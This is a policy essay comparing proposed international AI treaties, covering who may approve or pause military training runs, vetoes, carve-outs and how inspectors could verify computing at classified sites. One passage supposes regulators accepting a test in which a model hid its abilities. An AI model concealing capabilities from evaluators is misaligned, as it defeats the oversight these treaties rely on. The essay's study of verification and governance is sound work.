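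The understanding between the two leaders covers how armies use AI, so a defence ministry could train a model of any size and still comply by having an officer approve each major operation. The understanding does show that both leaders are willing to discuss military AI, which counts against the view that the subject is closed. But a promise about who gives the orders restricts an army much less than a limit on what it may build.

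Events in 2026 were not much more encouraging for a civilian-only regime. Trager and colleagues left armies out of their proposal, but three years after they published it, governments had not created anything like the organisation it described. One reason is that the US government treats the country's private laboratories as a strategic asset. The Straits Times reported that Bessent called their technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November. A government that thinks this way may resist limits on its companies almost as strongly as limits on its army, so exempting defence might save less time than supporters hope.

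Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China, but he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

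## Who may approve a training run, and who is exempt

A treaty that covers defence ministries must give someone the power to refuse their training runs. ControlAI's plan gives that power to a regulator in the ministry's own country, while the MIRI agreement gives it to inspectors from the United States and China. Under the conditional treaty, AI safety institutes would audit a model during its development and could call for a pause. Some proposals also create an international laboratory allowed to do work forbidden to everyone else.

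To compare them, suppose the defence ministry from the earlier examples is American and wants to train a model to summarise intelligence reports, using 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

### A licence from a national regulator

*A Narrow Path* calls on countries to create new institutions, laws and policies immediately in its first phase, with lasting international institutions to follow in the second. A developer would therefore apply for permission in its own country.

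A 2025 critique of the plan, written for a hackathon that ControlAI co-hosted, describes the national regulator's powers. Developers would need a licence for models over a certain size. They could deploy a model only after making a valid safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptably low. The regulator could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

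In its separate policy brief, ControlAI proposes turning the existing AI safety institutes into these regulators, which would check models before, during and after development. Besides the licences for training and for large data centres, anyone who builds on a licensed model would need an application licence. This is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. The British version of the brief makes approval automatic for applications that do not significantly increase the model's capabilities. The American version gives automatic approval to submissions that closely resemble existing licences, although the developer may still need permission from the regulator of a particular industry.

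The ministry's run is too small to need a training licence, but the ministry would need an application licence if it adapted a licensed commercial model instead. The regulator would then have to judge whether training on intelligence reports had given the model significant new abilities.

### When the applicant is the regulator's own government

These powers suit companies better than ministries, because a regulator cannot dissolve a defence ministry or auction its data centres. ControlAI describes the regulators as supervising "companies developing AI models", so it is unclear whether a ministry that trains its own model would apply for approval.

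Even if a government project applied to the national regulator for approval, the official deciding the application would work for the same state. A law could protect that official from dismissal, but the government could change the law, and the security services would decide which of the regulator's staff may see the project. If the regulator approved the project, other countries would have little reason to trust the decision.

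Nuclear regulators treat defence sites in two ways. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, but the Department of Energy oversees safety at its own weapons laboratories. In Britain, the civilian nuclear regulator licenses Aldermaston, where the country makes its warheads. This shows that a civilian regulator can supervise a defence site, but the British regulator's remit covers only the safety of the site and excludes the design of the weapon. An AI regulator would need to examine the model itself, which is the part a defence ministry most wants to keep secret.

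The emergency shutdown has a similar problem. *A Narrow Path* expects cloud providers and developers to be able to shut down a model. One reader worried that they would hesitate because doing so would be costly and painful. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down and letting companies sue if it did so needlessly, then wondered whether the plan's proposed on-chip controls were eventually meant to achieve this. A ministry with its own data centre would be both developer and provider, so until such controls exist, it would be responsible for shutting down its own model.

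### Could regulators in China be independent?

The plan calls for national regulators that are adequately independent of political decisions. The critic from the hackathon argues that this is unrealistic in China's political system, where regulators face pressure from the central government, local governments and the businesses that both support. The critic cites failed attempts in the early 2000s to regulate the power industry independently, and the events around the cancelled share sale of the financial company Ant Group in 2020. China's two main AI regulators also enforce the rules unevenly, in campaigns that follow the priorities of the state or the Communist Party.

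In the critic's scenario, China signs the treaty and its regulators follow it at first. Under pressure, they later let a company understate the size of a training run and accept a test in which a model hid its abilities. Such concessions accumulate until a leading company is close to superintelligence and the regulators either do not know or are helping.

Local officials could make this worse, because they gain from the growth and prestige that a successful AI company brings. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. That changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

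The critic recommends that the treaty require competence and verifiable results instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry. Agencies within Party-led ministries regulate that industry, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also conducts inspections. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, commented on a draft of the critique but do not appear to have published a reply. The critic thinks modest revisions could fix some of these problems and warns against concluding that a treaty with China is impossible. The United States and its leading AI companies may be the greater obstacle for now.

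For civilian AI this is a sensible correction, since international inspectors can partly make up for a weak national regulator. But the nuclear comparison does not extend to defence. China has nuclear weapons, and its agreement with the IAEA lets it choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Its armed forces also answer to the Party's Central Military Commission. A regulator inside an ordinary government ministry would have to refuse a much more powerful body to block a military training run.

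The objection also applies outside China. An American regulator may be able to resist pressure from a company or a senator, but the president commands the armed forces and appoints the heads of most agencies. Hardly any country has a regulator as independent as the plan assumes when the training run is military. A national licence can therefore control defence projects only if another country can check the decision.

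### Two governments in charge

The agreement by Scher and colleagues gives other countries that check by creating two bodies. The Executive Council sets overall policy and the budget, and initially has only the United States and China as members. The Coalition Technical Body is the expert agency, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

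The Council can make proactive decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body. Both countries must therefore accept the Director-General, and either can block changes to the rules.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of banned research without the Council's approval. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. For example, if a new algorithm made much smaller runs dangerous, the Director-General could lower the cap on training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If the United States objected because its army was planning a run between those two limits, the cap would return to 10^24 after 30 days, even if such runs were still dangerous.

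Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects who holds power in AI, and that the agreement will be easier to adjust if few countries have to consent. They say the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, none with a veto. Other Parties may join the Council's discussions by invitation, and the two powers could admit new members. Still, a country such as India might have to accept limits on its army for decades without a vote on them.

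### An American application to Chinese inspectors

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States would seek approval for the ministry's training run by first reporting it to the technical body and supplying all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. The technical body's staff can examine the data under supervision, at the site or by another secure method, and may ask for more documents. They can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. They also approve in advance a set of small changes the ministry may make to the procedure once training has started.

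American and Chinese inspectors then visit the training facility. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it can start, and either side may refuse or require changes. The inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices.

An American defence project of this size therefore needs a Chinese inspector's consent, and vice versa. This applies even if the project is secret, and regardless of how friendly the two governments are. The ministry can avoid the requirement only by staying below 10^22 FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of the compute it wants, or by obtaining an exemption.

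If the ministry had invented a better training method, the check on methods would stop it from using that method for this run until the technical body added it to the list. To get the method added, the ministry would have to disclose it to an agency that two governments supervise. This is partly intended, because Scher and colleagues want to stop new algorithms from undermining the limits. A defence laboratory would have to choose between using an older method and accepting a disclosure close to publication.

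Arms control inspectors usually have less power than this. The Soviet inspectors at the Utah rocket-motor plant could report a violation, but the United States did not need their permission to build a permitted motor. Some weapons have required two countries' consent, such as the American Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963, which neither country could launch alone. But the two countries were allies, and both wanted the missiles to work.

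Neither government would trust the other's regulator, for the reasons that weaken *A Narrow Path*, and shared approval means that neither has to. But the article gives no grounds on which an inspector may refuse and sets no deadline for an answer, whereas under the book draft 30 days of silence normally counts as approval. A Chinese inspector could delay an American project during a dispute about tariffs, and the Americans could do the same to the next Chinese run. People who want a halt may not mind, since delays mean less training, but the two defence ministries would mind a great deal, and the treaty needs their governments' support. A better article would require inspectors to approve any run that stayed within the limits, used listed methods and accepted monitoring, and to give written reasons for a refusal.

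A ministry in a third country would need approval from both the United States and China for its own training run, but could not block a run by either of them. Expanding the Executive Council would not fully solve this. A new member would gain a veto over the technical body but no say over individual runs, because the article on training names the United States and China as the countries whose inspectors must sign.

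### Who could stop the run once it has started

After the ministry starts training, the technical body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, including the finished version. Scher and colleagues leave the details of this monitoring to an annex, which would have to specify whether China may see the copies. The ministry would care far more about that than about whether China knew the size of the run.

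The technical body can pause a worrying run, but any member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions, and the text makes no exception for decisions about the member's own project. The United States could apparently veto an order to pause its own army's run. China could have refused to sign off on the run at the start, but it has no equivalent power to stop it later.

The veto seems to cover the technical body's decisions as well as its proposals to change the rules. One clause refers to the body's "decisions", and according to the notes, any member can veto its rapid decisions. A lawyer could still argue that the veto covers only proposed rule changes, because another clause refers to "recommendations". The drafters probably wanted to reassure the two powers that an international agency could not overrule them. They should still bar a member from vetoing a pause of its own training.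 The need for a pause is greatest when the government running the project does not want one, and a defence ministry that believed it was ahead of a rival would be under great pressure to continue.

### The safety institutes' power to pause

The conditional treaty would let the ministry begin training without foreign approval. If the run exceeded the treaty's threshold, AI safety institutes or other public bodies would evaluate the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Scholefield and colleagues want evaluators to have access to at least some of the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the ministry's security and management, and the institutes could require a safety case.

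In the paper's abstract, a network of institutes has the "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". The recommendations divide this power between the institutes, which determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the states, which then ensure that its development pauses. States also have the final responsibility for enforcement, so an institute's decision would depend on them to take effect.

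For a military model, the institute and the developer could belong to the same government. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science department, and its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. Neither has authority over a defence ministry under current law. The treaty would have to require the government to obey its own institute, and somebody abroad would need to know the institute's finding if the government ignored it.

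Foreign institutes might provide that check through the network, but the recommendations leave open whether one institute can order a pause, a majority must agree, or the developer's home institute decides. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together performed similar functions. The treaty would therefore have to specify which Chinese body could stop a military run, and how.

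It is also unclear whether a model may proceed when an institute cannot tell if it is safe. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which suggests that they would not approve a model if they were in doubt. The next sentence calls for a pause if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that doubt alone would not stop a model. Many test results would probably be inconclusive. The review cites Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

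The treaty should put the burden of proof on the developer, at least for large models. Scholefield and colleagues note that Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do, while admitting that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. A strict version of this rule could stop most development above the threshold, much as the bans do. A lenient version would let an ambitious ministry continue whenever its evaluators were unsure. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, but the conditional treaty appeals to governments partly because it leaves that choice open.

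### Could a defence project get a carve-out?

The MIRI agreement lets the technical body exempt activities from the normal limits through carve-outs. The clause names examples such as medical technology and also covers "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". A carve-out can allow a run above the cap of 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight. It can also create a presumption that the technical body will approve smaller runs that normally need approval. Either member of the Executive Council may veto a carve-out.

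This wording does not exclude military work. The navy might want a model that recognises mines in sonar images, or the air force one that predicts when helicopter parts will fail. Scher and colleagues say the carve-outs are for safe AI activities with a specific application, and both models have a narrow purpose, so a Director-General could reasonably accept them.

The ministry's model for summarising intelligence is a harder case. A model needs general knowledge and fluent language to summarise reports on any subject, and the agreement is meant to keep those abilities from advancing. The text's examples are also all civilian, and lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it. The Director-General would probably refuse the carve-out, and China could veto it anyway.

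The veto offers less protection if both powers want the same exception. Suppose each wants to train a military model with 10^25 FLOP. They jointly appoint the Director-General, both can decline to use their vetoes, and no other Party has a vote. If the Director-General judged both projects safe, they could go ahead. The presumption that unauthorised development is aimed at superintelligence would not apply either, because it excludes anything the technical body has explicitly authorised. The cap would still bind other Parties.

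This would require the Director-General to make a finding that many experts would dispute, and the technical body would still oversee the runs. But the agreement does not bar the two powers from relaxing the cap for themselves. Requiring other Parties' consent to any military carve-out would help, as would a public register of carve-outs with the reasons for each.

The text also leaves unclear whether a carve-out removes the need for the two inspectors' signatures. It presumes approval "from the CTB", the technical body, but elsewhere requires the inspectors to approve a run in writing. A ministry would argue that the presumption covers both approvals. The safer reading is that the inspectors must still sign, because they represent their governments and not the technical body.

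### One laboratory for everyone

Some drafters would have a single international institution develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, broadly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution legally allowed to train models above a suggested compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

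Their main argument is that audits of a finished model come too late if it can improve rapidly during training, so someone has to watch the process constantly and be able to abort it. They think this is only possible if all such training takes place in one tightly controlled facility. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) adds that a global compute cap would free the researchers from competition, so they could take as long as they needed. World leaders and experts would have to determine that further innovation was safe and beneficial before it went ahead.

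MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to design versions that people could understand and reliably limit. It would move on to more capable models slowly, and only if it could prove that these versions were safe. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as ones for medicine, and all member states would share the benefits.

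Hausenloy and colleagues would protect the laboratory about as strictly as a nuclear weapons programme. Its computers would stay off the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and face prison for revealing secrets. The three suggest putting the laboratory in a neutral location such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can stay secret, although Soviet spies worked inside it.

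A monopoly would prohibit separate American or Chinese military projects above the threshold. Member states would at first enforce it by ordering cloud providers to block large runs, which requires little new monitoring because providers already track their customers' usage. This would work for companies that rent their computers, but not for a defence laboratory that owns its chips. For such laboratories, member states would depend on verifying each other's compliance and, later, on controlling the supply of chips.

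Bilge's treaty and the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs and colleagues also reserve some development for a shared laboratory, but both set an upper limit that applies to the laboratory too. The convention could have a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and a body to settle disputes, so the laboratory's researchers would not have to judge their own work. The second phase of *A Narrow Path* includes a joint project called GUARD. One reader of the plan compared it to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD raise money by selling shares and access to its models.

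| Institution | Proposed by | What only it may do | Limit on its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Bilge | Develop models above 10^23 FLOP | Cap of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| MAGIC | Hausenloy and colleagues | Train models above 10^24 FLOP | Proof of safety before each advance |
| Joint AI lab | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Develop and run very high-risk AI | Ban on extreme-risk AI until safety measures exist |

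### Does a shared laboratory carry the same risk?

A reader of the Miotti draft noticed that it does not mention MAGIC, an international laboratory, and argued that exempting such a body from the cap would be a very bad idea. In the reader's view, the cap exists because nobody, including an international laboratory, knows how to build human-level AI safely. Countries will want to exceed the cap for their own important projects if it is low enough that doing so is certainly safe, and if it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, MAGIC should not exceed it.

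The reader also thought an exemption would be hard to defend politically. People can accept that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build, even to protect their country or cure cancer, but they are less likely to accept that it is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group. Defence ministries would surely raise this objection, since most consider themselves responsible.

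MAGIC's defenders can partly answer this. A laboratory without competitors can stop when it sees a warning, which a company or army in a race may feel unable to do. It could also learn a good deal from models near the cap before trying anything larger. These advantages reduce the risk of carelessness, but they do not help if careful researchers fail to recognise that a model has become dangerous, which was the reader's main concern.

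The laboratory could also make the cap on everyone else less effective. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC might find ways to get the same abilities from smaller models whose inner workings nobody understands. If those methods leaked, others could use them to make the largest existing models much more capable. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. They also accept that concentrating research in one place could slow progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be somewhat less secure.

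Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international research institute, so under the conditional treaty a joint laboratory would face the same audits as a company or, ideally, an army. Scher and colleagues likewise think that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to make advanced AI pursue human values. But one of their possible conditions for ending the halt is the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project, alongside years of proven success in alignment research. Under MAGIC, researchers would solve the safety problem in the joint laboratory, while MIRI wants much of it solved before such a laboratory builds anything more advanced.

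MIRI's order is safer if researchers can make enough progress with existing and smaller models. If they cannot, the halt might never end, and it would be better for a single supervised laboratory to continue the work than several competing armies. Any exemption for that laboratory should then have an upper limit, as in Bilge's treaty, and someone outside the laboratory should decide when to raise the limit.

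### The agency that could lift the ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* calls MAGIC's moratorium proposal promising, but its own articles are more cautious. States would negotiate to create an agency, mainly to verify compliance. The agency would also study highly powerful AI and adjust both of the treaty's thresholds. The ban above 10^24 FLOP could end if the agency obtained "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

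The Miotti draft does not expressly permit the agency to build superintelligence. Each state promises to prohibit its development, possession and use, a ban that would presumably apply to a laboratory on that state's territory. The agency might have to gather its evidence from smaller models and theory, and it's hard to see how either could prove that superintelligence is safe to deploy. If the states later let the agency train larger models, they would have created a version of MAGIC.

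It would also be awkward for an agency to judge the safety of work it hoped to do. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and split up its functions, partly because critics thought promotion had compromised safety. The Miotti draft could avoid a similar conflict by giving the final decision to the conference of states that reviews the threshold each year.

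Lifting the threshold would leave in place the Miotti draft's separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence, which the agency has no stated power to remove. The states would have to amend the treaty before anyone could lawfully use such systems, even if the agency had shown them to be safe. That may be an oversight, but it is a useful one, because governments would have to make the most important decision themselves.

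Under the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council would need consensus to end the halt. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place even if the other country and most of the world's researchers had concluded that it was safe to lift them.

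## Checking declared computing at classified sites

Someone has to check what the declared chips are doing, regardless of who approves a training run. At a defence laboratory or an intelligence agency, inspectors need to confirm that no prohibited training is taking place without learning what the computers are being used for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that shows each side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Methods that are reasonable for less sensitive data, such as road traffic figures, may be impractical for state secrets.

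Almost any measurement discloses some sensitive information. The code of a weapons simulation might reveal how a warhead works, and an hourly record of an intelligence agency's power use might show when it was preparing an operation. But the less the inspectors see, the harder it is for a rival government to believe their report.

### What the MIRI agreement lets inspectors do

Under Article VII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, Parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster, and the technical body chooses the methods. It could station inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or use mechanisms in the chips that report on their use. The operator could also declare each workload, or job the chips perform, and the technical body could have some re-run to check the declarations.

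Suppose an agency has 2,000 H100s and declares that they spent a month running an existing model. Power readings show roughly how much computation the chips did, and the declared workloads should add up to about that amount. Re-running a sample of the declared jobs tests whether they are real. If the chips did far more computation than the agency declared, the agency has to explain the difference. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

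The technical body may also restrict how the chips operate, which can reveal much less than monitoring them. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters. If slow cables connect the chips, they can run an existing model but cannot practically train a large one. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any of the agency's data.

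That would suit an agency that uses AI to translate documents, but it would cripple a machine like El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, because large simulations also need fast connections. For such machines, the agreement says the technical body could instead restrict the hardware to the 64-bit numbers that the simulations use. This would slow training but not prevent it. At half its peak speed on 64-bit numbers, El Capitan would still perform 10^24 operations in a little over eight days, so inspectors would need a second method.

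If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they stay off. This rule matters most for classified sites, because it means a ministry cannot cite secrecy to keep running chips that nobody can check. But the United States could apparently use its veto to block an order to switch off an American military cluster, a protection that a third country's defence ministry would not have.

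One of the listed methods goes further and lets the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Few defence ministries would want foreigners to be able to disable their computers. Because the Council decides by consensus, neither of its two members should be able to disable the other's chips, but together they could disable anyone else's.

### Less access at sensitive sites

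Under paragraph 5 of Article VII, the technical body is to vary its approach according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites might have more automated checks, "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors", and stricter security when inspectors enter. According to the notes, this should make the agreement easier for militaries and intelligence agencies to accept, since they may not want any monitoring. Executive Council members would work with them, through the technical body, to get the information that body needs while protecting their secrets.

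Scher and colleagues expect large data centres that previously trained frontier models to need closer monitoring, and sensitive sites to get less invasive monitoring. An intelligence agency's AI cluster may be both, and in the paragraph setting out these criteria they do not say which prevails. It would be better to let a site limit foreigners' access only if other methods gave the same level of assurance. This would be consistent with the shutdown rule, which has no exception for sensitive sites.

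Scher and colleagues concede that different treatment might hurt the agreement's viability if people see it as unfair. The United States and China have many of the world's most sensitive computers, and they also oversee the body that decides which sites count as sensitive. India would want an explanation if an Indian defence laboratory had to admit inspectors while an American one was monitored with sensors. Publishing the criteria for sensitivity and applying them to every Party would help, as would barring each Council member from any say in classifying its own sites.

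The paragraph is also of limited help to agencies, because it covers only the monitoring of chips. An agency that wants to do a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP still needs approval under the training article, which requires it to hand over its code and data. Lighter checks are therefore most useful to sites that run existing models, do no AI work, or train only very small models.

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. As long as existing models are not capable enough for their use to be a serious concern, inspectors at classified sites do not need to read the questions analysts ask the models.

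The agreement expects owners of small clusters to move them into larger facilities, but an intelligence agency is very unlikely to put its secret servers in a commercial data centre. Governments could instead move their classified clusters into a few secure buildings of their own, which would reduce the number of sites inspectors have to watch and the number of visits agencies have to prepare for.

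### What the other drafts provide

The treaty published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists almost the same methods for its International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to use, but leaves out the remote switch. It would also treat sites differently according to their sensitivity, though its one sentence on this does not mention giving foreign inspectors less access. It would re-run declared workloads "at an ISIA facility", whereas the MIRI agreement only requires the technical body to coordinate the re-running. Under the MIRI text, a defence ministry could therefore insist that its classified code and data never leave the building.

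*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* relies on each state's own reports of its hardware and leaves the inspection protocol to later negotiation. Its articles list no inspection methods and set no rule for classified sites. The closest provision is in the preamble, which supports efforts to find "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance". A defence ministry could sign without knowing what inspectors would ask to see, then use the negotiations to keep them out.

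*A Narrow Path* begins with national regulators, so in the early years any inspectors at a defence site would presumably be officials of the same country. The customer checks in ControlAI's separate licensing brief would reveal little when a ministry runs its own servers.

Scholefield and colleagues propose more checks for their conditional treaty: monitoring chips through customs and financial records, finding data centres by remote sensing, and allowing inspections, possibly by an international institution to reduce suspicion between states. They would also put tracking devices in the hardware if further research shows that these work. Their recommendations contain no special procedure for classified sites.

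Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible kind of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and hardware-based methods. For a site that a government has already declared, customs records can show that 2,000 chips went to an air force, and infrared images can show that the chips are running, but neither can distinguish a training run from weather forecasting. Only inspections and hardware-based methods, which the ranking puts last, could do so.

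The conditional treaty is milder than the bans in other respects, but it would require closer access to a classified model. Inspectors enforcing a ban need to know how much training took place, while auditors judging whether a model's risks are acceptable have to test the model, sometimes with access to its inner workings. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that public auditors with security clearances do the most sensitive tests, but a government would grant such clearances far more readily to its own citizens than to a rival's.

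### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for checking AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that continuous monitoring is routine, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools for use in AI governance. But the agency mainly checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military purposes, while the AI drafts would need inspectors to work inside military sites.

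The Chemical Weapons Convention, a closer precedent, allows inspectors to enter military sites on suspicion of a violation. Its Verification Annex provides for managed access, which lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

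The state may also limit chemical analysis to checking for the substances listed in the convention and their breakdown products. An inspector can then learn that a sample contains no nerve agent without learning which rocket fuel or explosive it contains.

A state that uses these rights to cover an object or refuse full access to a room must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

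The same procedure could work at the agency with 2,000 H100s. Before the inspectors came in, staff would log off the terminals and cover any labels showing project names. The inspectors would count the racks against the register, pick some at random, and check their seals and network cables. A small computer that both governments had examined would re-run, inside the building, a sample of the declared workloads. It would report only whether the results matched and whether the job had changed a model's parameters. If the agency refused to let the inspectors examine a rack, it would have to prove another way that the rack was not training a model, or switch it off.

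Chemicals leave traces that an inspector may find weeks later, but a computation leaves none unless something records it. An inspector who arrives after a training run has finished may see only idle chips. Inspectors checking AI training therefore need instruments that record computing between visits, and managed access would have to cover what those instruments record as well as what the inspectors see.

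The history of arms control supports this emphasis. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, reports that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the main method for AI, with on-site inspections as a backup. The comparison does not quite fit the MIRI agreement, because the Parties would do most of the checking, yet the technical body would have to pay for and maintain the kind of permanent equipment that institutions such as the IAEA have built up.

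Managed access has also faced less demanding tests than it would under an AI treaty. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested the kind of inspection the drafters designed these rules for, so most of the evidence that the rules protect secrets comes from exercises.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to find out how governments could verify rules on large-scale AI. They identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology and three on people, and each could in principle verify compliance without the others.

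| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chips run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but major security problems remain and owners might have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
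| Analogue sensors | Measure power and similar signals to check that declared work accounts for chip use | Could fit existing chips; technical problems remain, and trusted computers must do the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews of staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Has precedents, with uncertain effectiveness |
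| National intelligence | Gather evidence by human and technical means | Already exists, but other countries find the results hard to verify |

Only methods that rely on people are ready. The methods that could best protect a classified site need equipment that engineers have yet to build or properly test. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but do not expect the technical layers to be dependable against a determined state without substantial research progress. They call for funding, pilot programmes, and red-teaming, in which experts try to break a system to improve it.

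The tasks they list include building network taps that both sides can vet, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computing clusters that two governments can guard jointly. The clusters are especially useful for classified sites, because they would let a machine examine secret data and pass on only its conclusion. But each side would have to be sure the other had not altered the machine.

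Interviews with staff could provide some assurance sooner. At an intelligence agency, though, the staff who know most are subject to strict secrecy laws, and a foreign interviewer would pose a serious counter-intelligence risk. Scher and colleagues suggest that a researcher's home state could oversee interviews about banned research. A similar arrangement might make interviews acceptable at a classified data centre, though people would speak less freely.

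The other large review, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), considers five families of possible agreements. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, according to a summary of the same name by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the report. Such pessimism is right for defence sites, where inspectors should expect little goodwill. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) presents new tools that could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

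These sources are not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reviews, and Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI agreement, also contributed to the one by Harack and colleagues. This overlap is natural in a small field and doesn't make the findings wrong, but the engineers and security officials who run classified computers have reason to test the proposals themselves before relying on them.

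### How long the technology would take

The estimate that secure mechanisms in chips are two to five years away comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. It assumes that a competent state may secretly try to break the mechanism but would suffer major consequences if caught, an assumption that fits a rival's defence ministry fairly well. Less secure versions might be workable within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still considered two to five years the best estimate.

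Governments would then have to deploy the mechanisms. Aarne and colleagues thought that producing new chips with the mechanisms built in might take four years. Scher and colleagues think modifying existing chips could take one to two years if authorities already know where the chips are. On these figures, dependable remote monitoring would arrive three to seven years after serious work began.

Monitoring under the MIRI agreement would have to begin long before then. Scher and colleagues believe that current technology probably has weaknesses that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring. Until it improves, they expect verification to require either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay switched off. The promise of more automation and fewer foreigners would therefore reassure defence ministries least in the agreement's first years, when they would be most nervous about the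 agreement.

For those years, checks under paragraph 5 would have to rely on simpler measures. Slow cables, seals and cameras aimed only at the racks would suit an agency that runs existing models. A weapons laboratory might accept inspectors who stay at the door of the machine room and see the power readings but not the screens. Monitoring from outside the site would be even less intrusive. Scher and colleagues think power, heat and network traffic could provide some clues, but not enough for reasonable assurance.

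States have shared sensitive military data before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange almost all the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret them. They could do this partly because they had agreed in advance which measurements mattered. AI negotiators would also have to agree which readings from a classified computer are relevant to the training limit, and let the ministry withhold the rest.

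### How small a run inspectors could detect

The feasibility research concerns much larger projects than those the MIRI texts restrict. Baker and colleagues consider projects that run thousands of high-end chips for several months. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, which is 15 times MIRI's threshold for a ban and 1,500 times its threshold for requiring approval. Baker and colleagues chose this scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, and warn that smaller amounts of computing would require more precise methods.

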